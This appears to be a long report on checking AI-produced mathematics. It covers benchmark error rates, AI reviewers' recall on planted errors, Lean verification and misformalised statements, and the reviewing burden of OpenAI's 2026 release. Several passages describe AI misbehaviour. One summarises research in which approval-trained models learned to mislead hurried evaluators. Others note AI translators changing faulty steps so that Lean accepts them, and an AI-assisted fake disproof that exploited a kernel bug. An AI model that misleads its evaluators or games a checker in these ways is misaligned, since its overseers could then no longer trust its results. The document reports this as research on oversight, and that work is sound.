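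Errors were far more common in FrontierMath, a test that the research group Epoch AI built from 350 original problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. A problem typically takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest ones take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, it released a corrected version in June. The table uses the counts from *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, where Tier 4 is the hardest group.

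| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

*FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a newsletter commentary by abvx, reports that many of the mistakes were small, such as a lost minus sign, a count that was off by one, or a correct answer copied wrongly into the grading code. It also reports that GPT-5.5 helped find many of them. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a system that solved all 350 problems correctly would have scored only 58%.

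The 42% is far above MathArena's rate of major errors in new papers, partly because a slip anywhere in a long calculation usually changes the final number, while a theorem is often still true despite a slip in its proof. The 42% is not the share of faulty problems that reviewers missed, because Epoch AI doesn't report how many they caught before the test came out.

### Does fluent writing hide errors?

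Among human authors, fluency is a reasonable sign of competence, because it usually takes years of study to write convincingly about an advanced subject. AI systems can write just as convincingly about mathematics they have got wrong. Mohammed Abouzaid of First Proof said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the AI answers in the first batch had been very difficult to check, partly because no human who understood all the words would have made the same mistakes. A referee who checks only the places where a competent human might go wrong could therefore miss an AI's mistakes.

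Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, missed an error in a text written by AI. He had two AI models write an introduction to a theory he needed for his project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and he read through the result. In Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), he recalls that a team called Logos then ran the text through its own AI tool, which found an explicit counterexample to one of the claims. The mistake was in the description of a standard construction, where an expert might not expect one. Experts also miss errors in human writing, as readers of Voevodsky's false lemma did for years, so we can't conclude from this case that the AI's style was to blame.

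AI text could make referees more careful. Many referees relax when they know and trust the author of a human paper, but they can't do that with AI text. Yuen wrote that he normally gets suspicious when a paper buries its main idea. Referees who have learned that AI systems tend to hurry through the hardest step also know where to look, and those at First Proof caught the false citations there. But the systems they tested used models from the spring of 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to see.

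The best-known experiments on this question are older and tested a different task. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to give answers that people would approve of, then asked evaluators to judge the answers in a limited time. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often after the models were trained, and the models had not become better at the tasks. The tasks were reading questions and short programming problems, and the experiment compared AI answers before and after training, not AI writing with human writing. It is good evidence that training on approval can make errors harder for hurried people to spot, but a referee with a week to read a proof might not be fooled so easily.

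Nobody has planted the same errors in AI-written and human-written proofs of equal length and compared how many of them experts find, which would answer the question directly. That experiment would need far more refereeing than First Proof could arrange, since its 30 referees wrote at most 117 reports. If each proof had one planted error, and referees found it 60% of the time in human proofs and 45% of the time in AI proofs, the experimenters would need about 170 reports on each kind of proof, or 340 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

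## Do AI reviewers find the errors that people miss?

AI reviewers sometimes find errors in published papers that their authors and referees overlooked, and in recent tests the best systems found more than half of the subtle errors that researchers had planted. They also miss errors that people catch. The main tests had only AI systems look for the errors, so it is hard to say how much a person and an AI system would miss together.

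### How researchers test an AI reviewer

Researchers give an AI system papers with planted errors, or with errors that the authors have admitted, and ask it to list suspected errors. They measure its recall (the share of known errors it lists) and its precision (the share of listed errors that are real).

The same mistake can be described in many ways, so someone has to decide whether an item on the AI's list matches a known error. Researchers usually leave this to another AI model, called the judge. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* used three judges from different companies, which voted. For one of the reviewed papers, a researcher also made all 132 decisions by hand, without seeing the votes, and agreed with the judges on 127. In the other five cases, the judges credited a system with finding an error and the researcher did not. The average detection rate on that paper was therefore slightly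 higher according to the judges, at 35% compared with the researcher's 31%.

The judges agreed closely on which planted errors a system had found, but they agreed much less on whether a complaint about an unaltered paper was wrong.

### Three tests from 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, AI reviewers did badly on real errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called SPOT, made of 83 papers with 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged. Fifty-nine of the errors led to published corrections and 32 to retractions. Some of the papers were withdrawn preprints, so referees had not necessarily missed all of the errors. A system got credit only if it located an error and described it correctly.

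The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found about 19 of the 91 errors (21.1% recall), but it reported roughly 300 in total (6.1% precision). None of the other models found much more than 10% of the errors.

The true precision was probably higher, because Son and colleagues counted every complaint that did not match one of the 91 errors as a false alarm. They thought it highly unlikely that many of these complaints were correct. That is hard to believe given the survey by Bianchi and colleagues, which implies that the average machine-learning paper has about four real mistakes, most of them minor.

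The models also found very different kinds of errors. Given four attempts, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, which made up 27 of the 91 errors. GPT-4.1 found 44% of the duplicated images and fewer than 5% of the errors in equations and proofs.

Repeated attempts helped less than one might hope, because a model tends to miss the same errors each time. On average, o3 found 18% of the errors in a single attempt (by a slightly different measure from the 21%) and 38% in at least one of four. Four attempts would have found 56% if all the errors had been equally hard and the attempts independent.

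*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, November 2025) is a larger test, with 713 altered papers that each contain one planted error. The original papers had been accepted by a leading machine-learning conference. Two models, GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed each paper's main claims, then rewrote passages to undermine them. The researchers discarded an error if the model that wrote it rated it as too easy, or could find it when told that the paper contained an error. This left only about 7% of GPT 5's 9,154 errors.

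GPT 5 did best of the five models tested. It marked the faulty passage in 39.1% of papers when it could mark ten passages in each, and in 19.2% when it could mark only three. The filtering made the test unusually hard, especially for GPT 5, which had already failed to find the errors in 265 of the papers. But a model only had to mark the right passage, not explain what was wrong with it.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, from November 2026, reports much higher figures. It used 357 errors, at three levels of severity, planted in 30 astrophysics and machine learning preprints. The three strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the "subtle" errors. The weakest two, both small models trained to review papers, found fewer than 5% of even the blatant errors.

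But many of these subtle errors were trivial. One replaced "effect" with "affect", and another changed an upper limit in an abstract from 0.34 to 0.35. On the machine-learning papers, the systems found 71% of the typos and similar slips, but only 45% of the errors at the next level of severity, such as a methods description that contradicts the results. The 57% to 73% is therefore a poor guide to how often these systems find a subtle error that undermines a paper.

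These tests can't show how fast AI reviewers are improving, because the researchers used different errors and different rules for giving credit. The best recall rose from 21% to 39% and then to at least 57% over 18 months. Models certainly got better in that time, and companies have since released stronger ones than any in these tests.

### What the instructions change

The same model can find twice as many errors or more when somebody tells it what to check. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of instructions. The table shows the share of planted errors each system found. Claude Code is a program that lets the Claude model open files and run calculations.

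| System | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 29% | 61% | 34% | 73% |

When Claude Code had only the one-sentence request, it wrote no programs to check the numbers in the astrophysics papers, although it could have. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21.

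A 471-word set of instructions, which did little more than name the kinds of error to look for, achieved most of the gain. But on astrophysics papers, it also led to many more false alarms. Between 17% and 27% of the models' complaints about unaltered papers were clearly wrong, compared with 3% to 6% under the longer instructions. The checklist that junior doctors used to assess trial reports also led to more false alarms.

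Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. In astrophysics, 30% of them failed the researchers' checks, and in machine learning, 67% did. Those checks used part of Skepthical, the researchers' own AI reviewer, so some of the rejected complaints may have been right.

Skepthical also has to open the papers that a manuscript cites. In astrophysics it found 47% of the planted errors about the contents of other papers, and no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could have looked up the same papers but never did. The advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature. Skepthical took about 24 minutes and cost $2.41 per paper, so even a much less accurate system could be worth running before a person spends several hours on a review.

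### Checking a proof in small pieces

AI systems have trouble with long proofs partly because a step may depend on the exact wording of something many pages earlier. Barkallah and colleagues developed a method called pseudo-formalisation to deal with this. It copies the structure of a proof written for a proof assistant but keeps ordinary language, and it works in four steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a series of short blocks. Each block states its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, and names any other blocks it relies on. The model can also compare the new version with the original and correct any differences.
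2. The model checks each block separately, assuming that the blocks it relies on are correct.
3. The model goes through the resulting complaints, drops those too minor to matter at the chosen level of strictness, and gives a verdict on the whole proof.
4. The program repeats the process several times and accepts the proof only if every run does.

One of their examples is an AI-written answer to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An early part of the answer shows that a set S can't contain both a number d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement and not the second. A person reading straight through could easily remember the earlier result as slightly stronger than it was. The checker had access to both statements and caught the mistake.

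Barkallah and colleagues then tested the method on the 24 errors they had collected from First Proof's referees. In one run using the method, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with a precision of 77%. When it read the proofs in their original form, it found 54% with a precision of 76%. The difference is only about three errors, so the true advantage could be much smaller or larger. More runs raised the share found to 71% with the method but hardly raised it with the original proofs.

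Errors in research papers were harder to find. For a larger test, Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 arXiv papers with 109 errors that the authors had later corrected. A smaller model still missed about 40% of these errors after eight runs, with or without the rewriting. It also flagged several possible errors per paper that did not match any correction, although some may have been real errors that the authors never noticed.

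If the model fills a gap while rewriting the proof into blocks, the checker passes a proof that was incomplete in the original. Comparing the two versions in the first step should catch some of these changes, but a model does that comparison too. A proof assistant would at least guarantee that the steps in the rewritten version were valid.

### Proofs from Euclid

AI reviewers do better on older and simpler mathematics. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Claude Opus wrote three proofs of each of the 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, which cover number theory as well as geometry. Experts upheld 26 of an AI judge's 29 reports of errors in these 1,395 proofs.

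The experts were two of the paper's own authors, and they read the judge's explanation before deciding whether the judge was right, which may have made them more inclined to agree. The judge also had a traditional proof of each proposition to compare with the AI's. Its instructions were to pass any proof it was unsure about, which reduces false alarms but lets more errors through.

The experts checked only 18 proofs for missed errors, chosen at random from the 371 that reached Euclid's result by a different route, and found none. But even if 15% of those 371 proofs had been faulty, a sample of 18 would have contained no faulty ones about one time in twenty. The judge's recall is therefore unknown. The judge also reported no errors in any of the proofs by two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, probably because those models are better at proofs, though it may also have missed some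 of their mistakes.

### A flaw that the models accepted

AI models can be much better at following an objection than at coming up with one. Toda's main test in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) was a 1985 paper on asset bubbles by the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole. The paper has more than 2,000 citations, and one of its propositions is false. Toda and a colleague published a counterexample in *Econometrica* in May 2026, more than 40 years after the paper appeared.

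At one point in the proof, Tirole shows that a certain quantity shrinks to zero and concludes that the interest rate must settle at a particular level. But he does not rule out that the interest rate grows without limit while the economy's capital falls to zero.

Toda tried four AI systems on the paper, and none reported this flaw at first. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro came closest. Toda asked it to check only that proposition's proof, with memory and web search turned off, and it replied that the proof was not fully rigorous but that the result and core reasoning were correct. When Toda asked why the interest rate had to settle, it agreed that the step was unjustified. After several more prompts, it produced a complete counterexample, different from the published one. Gemini 3.5 Flash defended the proof through several rounds of questions, until Toda uploaded the correction.

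ChatGPT found the flaw at the first request in two of the four papers Toda tried. His conclusion that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance holds for Tirole's paper but understates those two results. One of the two was a 1992 paper by Narayana Kocherlakota, whose proof wrongly assumed that a sequence of numbers that never settles down must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. A counterexample is sin(√t), which swings between −1 and 1 forever as t runs through the whole numbers. The swings take longer and longer, so the change from each number to the next shrinks towards zero. ChatGPT gave a similar counterexample and a corrected proof that Toda thought more elegant than the one he had helped publish.

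Corrections to both papers had been public for years, so they may have been in the model's training data. Tirole's paper is the cleanest test of whether a model can find an unknown flaw, but it is only one paper, and newer models might do better. Even so, an editor who had asked any of these systems whether the proposition was true would have received a reassuring answer.

### Problems in a 940-page draft

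AI's speed is easier to demonstrate. On 20 November 2026, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely related to how the prime numbers are distributed. Masullo had worked on the proof for about 12 years without AI, and Brian Conrad, his former supervisor at Stanford, had been reading it for months. They had planned to spend about another year revising and checking it, but Vakil released the draft early because that day a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof made with Claude.

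About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems "identified with the assistance of different AI models" (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). At ten minutes a page, one person would need about 157 hours to read the draft once.

财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news agency, says that readers using AI thought one key calculation in the draft might be wrong and another step did not follow. The part meant to deliver the final conclusion contained only placeholder text, which readers could notice without AI. Masullo said that the draft was not fit to submit and that he knew it had many errors.

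This was therefore an easier test than a finished paper, and we can't calculate a detection rate from it. Nobody has said how many serious errors the draft contains, how many of the AI systems' objections were wrong, or whether Conrad had already found the same problems. But a referee who started with such a list would know which pages to read first.

### Do people and AI systems miss the same errors?

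The separate detection rates of a person and an AI system don't show how many errors the two would find together, because that depends on how much their finds overlap. Suppose the person finds 30% of the errors in a paper and the system finds 60%. Together they find 60% if the system finds everything the person does, 72% if their finds are independent, and 90% if they find entirely different errors.

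AI and human reviewers don't always miss the same errors. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found real mistakes in papers that had passed review, and GPT-5.5 missed about a third of the errors that First Proof's referees had reported. But both miss some errors, such as Tirole's, which went unnoticed for 40 years.

None of the three large tests had human reviewers search the same papers as the AI. AI found 57% to 73% of one set of planted errors and the BMJ's reviewers found about 30% of a different set, so these rates don't show that AI is twice as good. First Proof comes closer to a comparison, but its referees' reports served as the list of correct answers. If GPT-5.5 found a real error that every referee had missed, Barkallah and colleagues would have counted it as a false alarm.

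One of Toda's experiments tested models on an error that human reviewers had missed. The error was in a proof in a paper that he and John Stachurski published in 2019, after three other journals had rejected it. Ten reviewers and advisers had assessed the paper, but Toda says none of them seemed to have read the proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the gap on the first request, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro called the proof correct. The comparison favors ChatGPT, because a correction had been public since 2020. Still, the case suggests that an AI reviewer could be useful simply because it reads the parts that people skip.

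There is better evidence about how much the errors found by different AI systems overlap. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Skepthical found 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, and Claude Code, with detailed instructions, found 61%. The correlation between their results was only 0.27, so together they found about 83%. For numerical errors there was almost no correlation, and together they found about 98%. An editor who uses two AI reviewers should therefore choose two that work differently.

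## What is left for people to check when a computer verifies the proof?

Once a proof assistant accepts a proof, people no longer have to search the argument for mistakes, but they still have to check that it proves the intended theorem. Even experts can miss mistakes in the theorem's formal statement. In one set of 50 formal statements that experts had written and reviewed, AI audits found mistakes in 11. But checking the statement is much less work than refereeing the proof, especially when the theorem is famous. For the Riemann hypothesis, it means checking a few lines instead of a proof of 17 million lines.

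### The kernel and the statement

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. To produce one in Lean, a mathematician first writes the theorem in Lean's language, and this version is called the formal statement. The mathematician or an AI system then writes a proof in the same language, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, including the plausible-looking steps that referees pass over.

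According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard writes a formal version that leaves out "positive". This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

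Nobody could prove the false version, so anyone who tried would probably discover the mistake. But Lean would accept a one-line proof of its opposite, that the equation has a solution. A reader who overlooked the missing word might think a computer had disproved Fermat's Last Theorem.

Definitions can cause the same trouble. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives examples from collections of formal problems used to test AI systems. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a − b + b = a fails when a is 2 and b is 3. One problem required that a sequence have no period shorter than N. Every sequence repeats after zero steps, so no sequence met the condition, and Lean would have accepted a proof of any conclusion about sequences that did.

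It can also be hard to tell whether a dropped hypothesis matters. Ammanamanchi and colleagues got their own first example wrong, in a paper that passed review at ICML. The example is a textbook exercise about a linear map T on a vector space V. It asks for a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T, and that T maps onto the whole range of T. The exercise assumes that V is finite-dimensional. The formal statement omits this assumption, which they call essential. But the null space has a complement in any vector space, by the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, and that complement is the required U. The formal statement is therefore true and more general than the exercise.

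### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the release contained about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in 175,187 files, with no comments. A four-page note described the ideas only in fragments. Alpöge also had a draft in ordinary prose, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and he chose not to publish it.

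At 200 lines an hour, the recommended speed for reviewing code, one person would need about 41 years of full-time work to read the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which its members review.) Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers four questions that Buzzard had published eight days before the release:

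1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Alpöge had used the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, prints it in full. In ordinary notation, it says:

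For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, so the statement would be false without the condition about n, which excludes those points. The formula has n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The statement also excludes s = 1, because the zeta function has no value there but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere.

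A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Volunteers tested the definition indirectly by combining the new proof with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The inequality is that the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ × n × ln(ln n), where γ is about 0.577. It doesn't involve the zeta function, so a mistake in that definition could not change its meaning.

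Compiling the code mainly required computing power. When Anthropic earlier asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He refused to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Sutherland finished compiling the Riemann proof on the day of its release, and dozens of others soon reported doing the same.

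To check that the code proved the right theorem, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that this statement was identical to the theorem Alpöge had proved. This check matters because a program could redefine a familiar term or add the desired conclusion as an axiom somewhere in 17 million lines. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

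People had reason to worry about the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how a fake disproof of a famous conjecture, made with AI assistance, got past both Lean's kernel and an outdated independent checker in July 2026. Volunteers therefore ran the Riemann proof through several kernels written by different people. One of them, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

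Con-leche comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) points out that the compiler used to build con-leche could still have bugs, which is why the volunteers also used a version in another programming language. Joachim Breitner, who created con-leche with Claude's help, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

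These checks settle whether the theorem is true but don't explain why. Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole proof, and he wrote that he had not mastered large parts of it. The joint statement leaves explaining it to other mathematicians.

People can also misread what the code proves. Four more theorems in the release extend the result to a family called Dirichlet L-functions. News of the proof called the extended result the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians often use that name for a claim about much broader families, which the code does not cover.

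### When there is also a written proof

Torres notes that the Riemann proof had no written version to compare with the code. Most AI results in Lean come with a paper, but as with the *Annals* theorems, an accepted Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that an AI system translating a written proof succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may change a faulty step instead of translating it.

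Their main example is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This mismatch does not cast doubt on the theorem itself, because the Lean proof uses a statement from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of formal statements, as its maintainers report in *Formal Conjectures* (2026). But people still have to referee the written argument to find out whether it works.

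Sometimes the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard found this in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, so a reader has to open the file to find out what Lean checked.

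### How often experts get formal statements wrong

Browning and colleagues took ten months to translate the 50 statements at the start of this section from the *Annals of Mathematics*. They reviewed each statement in depth for missing hypotheses and mishandled special cases before running any AI audits. The audits still revealed mistakes in 11 of the formalisations (22%), separate from the seven papers that omitted an assumption. The team fixed every problem before release, and nobody has found another misformalisation since.

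The 22% is not a miss rate, because Browning and colleagues don't report how many mistakes their manual review had already caught.

Other collections have had more problems. ProofNet is a set of undergraduate exercises that researchers have used for years to test AI systems. *Ground False* reports an audit of 367 ProofNet statements using Lean, an AI judge and human review. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures, which covers research problems, audited a fixed set of 100 statements, half of which were simpler supporting statements.

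| Collection | Statements | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| *Annals* project | 50 | 11 misformalised (22%) |
| ProofNet | 367 | 104 false (28%) and another 100 unfaithful (27%) |
| Formal Conjectures, fixed set | 100 | At least 14 unfaithful |
| Formal Conjectures, whole collection | 3,604 | 511 fixes merged by 2 October 2026 |

The last row comes from Browning and colleagues. Dividing 511 by 3,604 gives 14%, but that isn't an error rate, because one statement can need several fixes and other mistakes may remain. In their paper, the maintainers count 291 fixes and 7,559 statements, including thousands of small tests and supporting results. In the audit behind *Ground False*, the share of unfaithful statements in six other collections ranged from 4.8% to 60%, so the care that goes into a collection makes a large difference.

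In 252 of the maintainers' 291 cases, the original problem was clear and the mistake arose in translation. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required an odd coefficient for every power of x, including powers above the polynomial's degree. Those coefficients are zero, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition.

Some of these mistakes don't threaten people who rely on verified theorems, because Lean will never accept a proof of a false statement. Excluding its 104 false statements, ProofNet has 263, of which 100 are unfaithful. If an AI system proved all 263, 38% of the verified theorems would differ from the exercises they came from. Some differences would be harmless, as when a statement is more general than the exercise. Of the 14 unfaithful statements in the Formal Conjectures set, four were impossible to prove, seven were slightly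 different problems of at least equal difficulty, and only three were weaker than intended. Weaker statements are the most dangerous, because Lean can accept a proof of one while the real problem remains open.

Trying to prove a statement can expose mistakes that readers miss. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run an AI prover on both the statements and their negations, and most of the proofs it finds reveal a misformalisation. This works well for statements that are false or far too easy. A statement that is only slightly too weak may still be hard to prove, so the attempt doesn't look suspicious.

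### People and AI as judges of formal statements

Researchers have also asked people to judge whether formal statements are faithful to the originals, and later checks have overturned some of their verdicts. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a majority of human reviewers agreed with AI judges on 54 of 59 statements, but one of the statements that both accepted was wrong. It used a definition of an infinite sum that requires the total to be the same whatever the order of the terms. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … adds up to ln 2, but rearranging its terms can change the total. The formal theorem would therefore exclude this series, although the original theorem had no such restriction.

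*Fyan* (2026) describes a recheck of 300 statements that experts had labelled, half of them as unfaithful. The recheck changed 56 labels, all on statements that the experts had accepted. Much of the change came from a stricter rule, which allowed only differences that a reader would see at a glance. But the experts had also accepted a false statement that omitted the condition that a region be connected. A review in *SemantEq* (2026) overturned 102 labels that had marked two formal statements as equivalent. The review covered only pairs labelled as equivalent, so it can't show how often people reject a good statement.

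AI judges make different mistakes. The judge in *ProofPatch* (2026) flagged 87% of unfaithful statements, but on graduate-level mathematics only 40 of its 78 flags were right. An expert would have to check all 78 to find those 40, which can still be worthwhile when the statements are short.

### Why famous statements are safer

Hundreds of people can check the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and many had reason to do so before a proof existed. The statement is short, uses definitions that appear in many other theorems, and has known consequences, such as Robin's inequality, that people can test separately. Mathlib's version was written before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Formal Conjectures offers the same protection for other well-known problems. In 2026, people used its existing statements to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture,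 a long-standing problem about polynomials.

A new theorem often needs new definitions, which can make its formal statement a long document that people have to review. At the time of Buzzard's post, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of code that were not in Mathlib. The Hodge conjecture is as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, but even a famous statement is hard to check if the library lacks the definitions it needs.

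The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. At 200 lines an hour, reading them would take 28 hours. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups carefully. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. A definition that was too broad, however, would leave the theorem true but weaker.

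Much current research can't yet be stated formally. Browning and colleagues rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how hard it would be to formally state the main theorems of 207 *Annals* papers. They formalised none of the 74 they rated 4 or 5.

### Reasoning that has no formal statement

Software is the main field outside mathematics where people can write down exactly what they want to prove, such as that a program never reads the wrong part of a computer's memory. Langley (2026) explains in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, almost all that matters is whether a proof exists. Proofs used to take a lot of work. The engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the software. AI systems can now do much of that work, but people still have to decide what the program should do.

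Everyday reasoning is much harder to turn into a formal statement, even when the subject is mathematics. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) used AI to translate ordinary solutions into Lean. It estimated that only about 43% of the statements Lean verified captured the original problem, although this estimate rests on 45 examples that one person judged. For a problem whose answer was 129, a verified statement said only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. This is true, but it omits the condition that made 129 the answer.

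In experimental science, most of what a reviewer needs to know can't be derived from axioms. A proof assistant could confirm that a p-value follows from a set of numbers, but not that the researchers in a trial measured infections properly. Somebody has to check that against the trial's records.

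## What do these rates mean for human oversight of AI reasoning at scale?

Experts would need about 5,800 to 7,200 hours to read every manuscript in OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release once. At the detection rates measured in medicine, they would still pass most of the flawed manuscripts. Reading a random sample takes much less time, but finding no errors in it means little without an estimate of how often the reviewers miss them. Proof assistants remove most of the work where a theorem has a formal statement, and AI reviewers can shorten the rest, but people still have some checking to do in both cases.

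### What OpenAI released

On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an internal model and said that "many" of the proofs came with Lean versions. It gave no totals, and later reports counted different things. Retraction Watch counted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, while The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) counted more than 350 findings. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of The Verge's reporting, gives 719 manuscripts, the number left after OpenAI withdrew three.

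| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems the model attempted | More than 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 |
| Manuscripts posted on 6 October | 722 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn on 7 October | 3 |
| Manuscripts repaired by 10 October | 14 |
| Main results formalised in Lean | 300 |

Reports differ most on the share with formal proofs. According to Signal Desk, OpenAI said it had formalised 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) also gives 42%, but in a passage about the 372 problems, 42% of which would be only 156. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* put the share at about a third in November. The 300 is the best figure to use because it is the only count, although some manuscripts may contain more than one main result.

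The three withdrawals came from a single sign error. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the papers on computer science and related subjects, quotes an earlier notice from OpenAI that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

It would help to know who found each error. If OpenAI's model found them by rechecking its own work, it has probably checked every manuscript the same way. If outside readers found them, they did so in whichever manuscripts they happened to open first, and the others could contain many more. Either way, the 17 manuscripts withdrawn or repaired in the first few days are a minimum count of those with errors.

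The number of failed attempts is another reason for caution. The model failed on about ten problems for each one in the release, so OpenAI's checks had to reject a great many bad proofs. If only 1% of the failed attempts had ended in a wrong proof that passed those checks, about 37 of the 372 published results (10%) would be wrong. A Lean proof of the right statement removes this risk, but most of the manuscripts didn't have one.

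### The cost of one reading

Referees for mathematics journals typically spend eight to ten hours on a paper. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would take one person 5,776 to 7,220 hours, or three to four years of full-time work. Some papers take far longer. At 50 hours each, the same manuscripts would take 36,100 hours, or about 20 years.

Refereeing all 722 manuscripts would take only a couple of weeks if a different qualified person took each one, but very few people are qualified to referee any particular one. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists both work on the Unique Games Conjecture (a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately) and a counterexample about tilings in three dimensions. An expert on one may not be able to referee the other, and the few specialists in each subject already have other papers to referee.

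Mathematicians also have good reasons to let others read the work first. Signal Desk reports that Kevin Buzzard saw three options: read work that may be wrong, wait for other people to read it, or wait for a formal proof. Waiting is sensible for each mathematician, but if they all wait, nobody finds the errors. The writing is also uninviting. Brendan Hassett of Brown University said the paper closest to what he knows made little sense on a quick read.

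OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, but a referee would need 16 to 19 hours to read what the model wrote about each problem, which averages nearly two manuscripts.

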